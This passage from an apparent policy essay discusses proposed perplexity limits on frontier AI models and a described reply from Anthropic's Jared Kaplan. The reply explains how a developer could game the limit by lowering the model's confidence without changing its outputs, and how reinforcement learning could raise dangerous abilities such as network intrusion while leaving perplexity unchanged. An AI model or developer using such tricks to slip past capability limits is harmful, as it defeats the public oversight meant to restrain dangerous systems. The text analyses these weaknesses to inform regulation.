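exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models without proven safeguards. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and has been standard in the field for decades.

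Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, suppose a developer makes the model above less confident, so that it gives each correct word a probability of 0.25 but still ranks it first. Its perplexity rises from 2 to 4. If the minimum allowed perplexity were 3, the altered model would pass, although it would produce the same words as before when it always picks its top-ranked word.

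An inspector who had the model could look for that trick. Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more of this training. If that happened, the rule would change how companies build dangerous abilities without doing much to limit those abilities.

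The exchange is a small example of the mutual policing that Rees described. Anthropic had the expertise to find the weakness within days, and it published its own data. But it competes with OpenAI, so it had a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. Outsiders can check Kaplan's argument without trusting his motives, but they could not have produced Anthropic's figures.

The proposal also fits what Wei's interviewees meant by agenda-setting, because the companies would choose both the limits and how to measure them. In Stigler's terms, an agreement among the leaders could protect their position if it stopped a rival from overtaking them. It could also restrain the leaders most, since they would reach each limit first. The outcome depends on where the limits lie and who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

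Governments could adopt the idea without leaving those decisions to developers. Companies would propose measures and criticise each other's. A public institute would choose several and run the tests itself, keeping some of them secret. A regulator would then decide whether a developer may pass the limit, and would have the power to stop any developer it refused.
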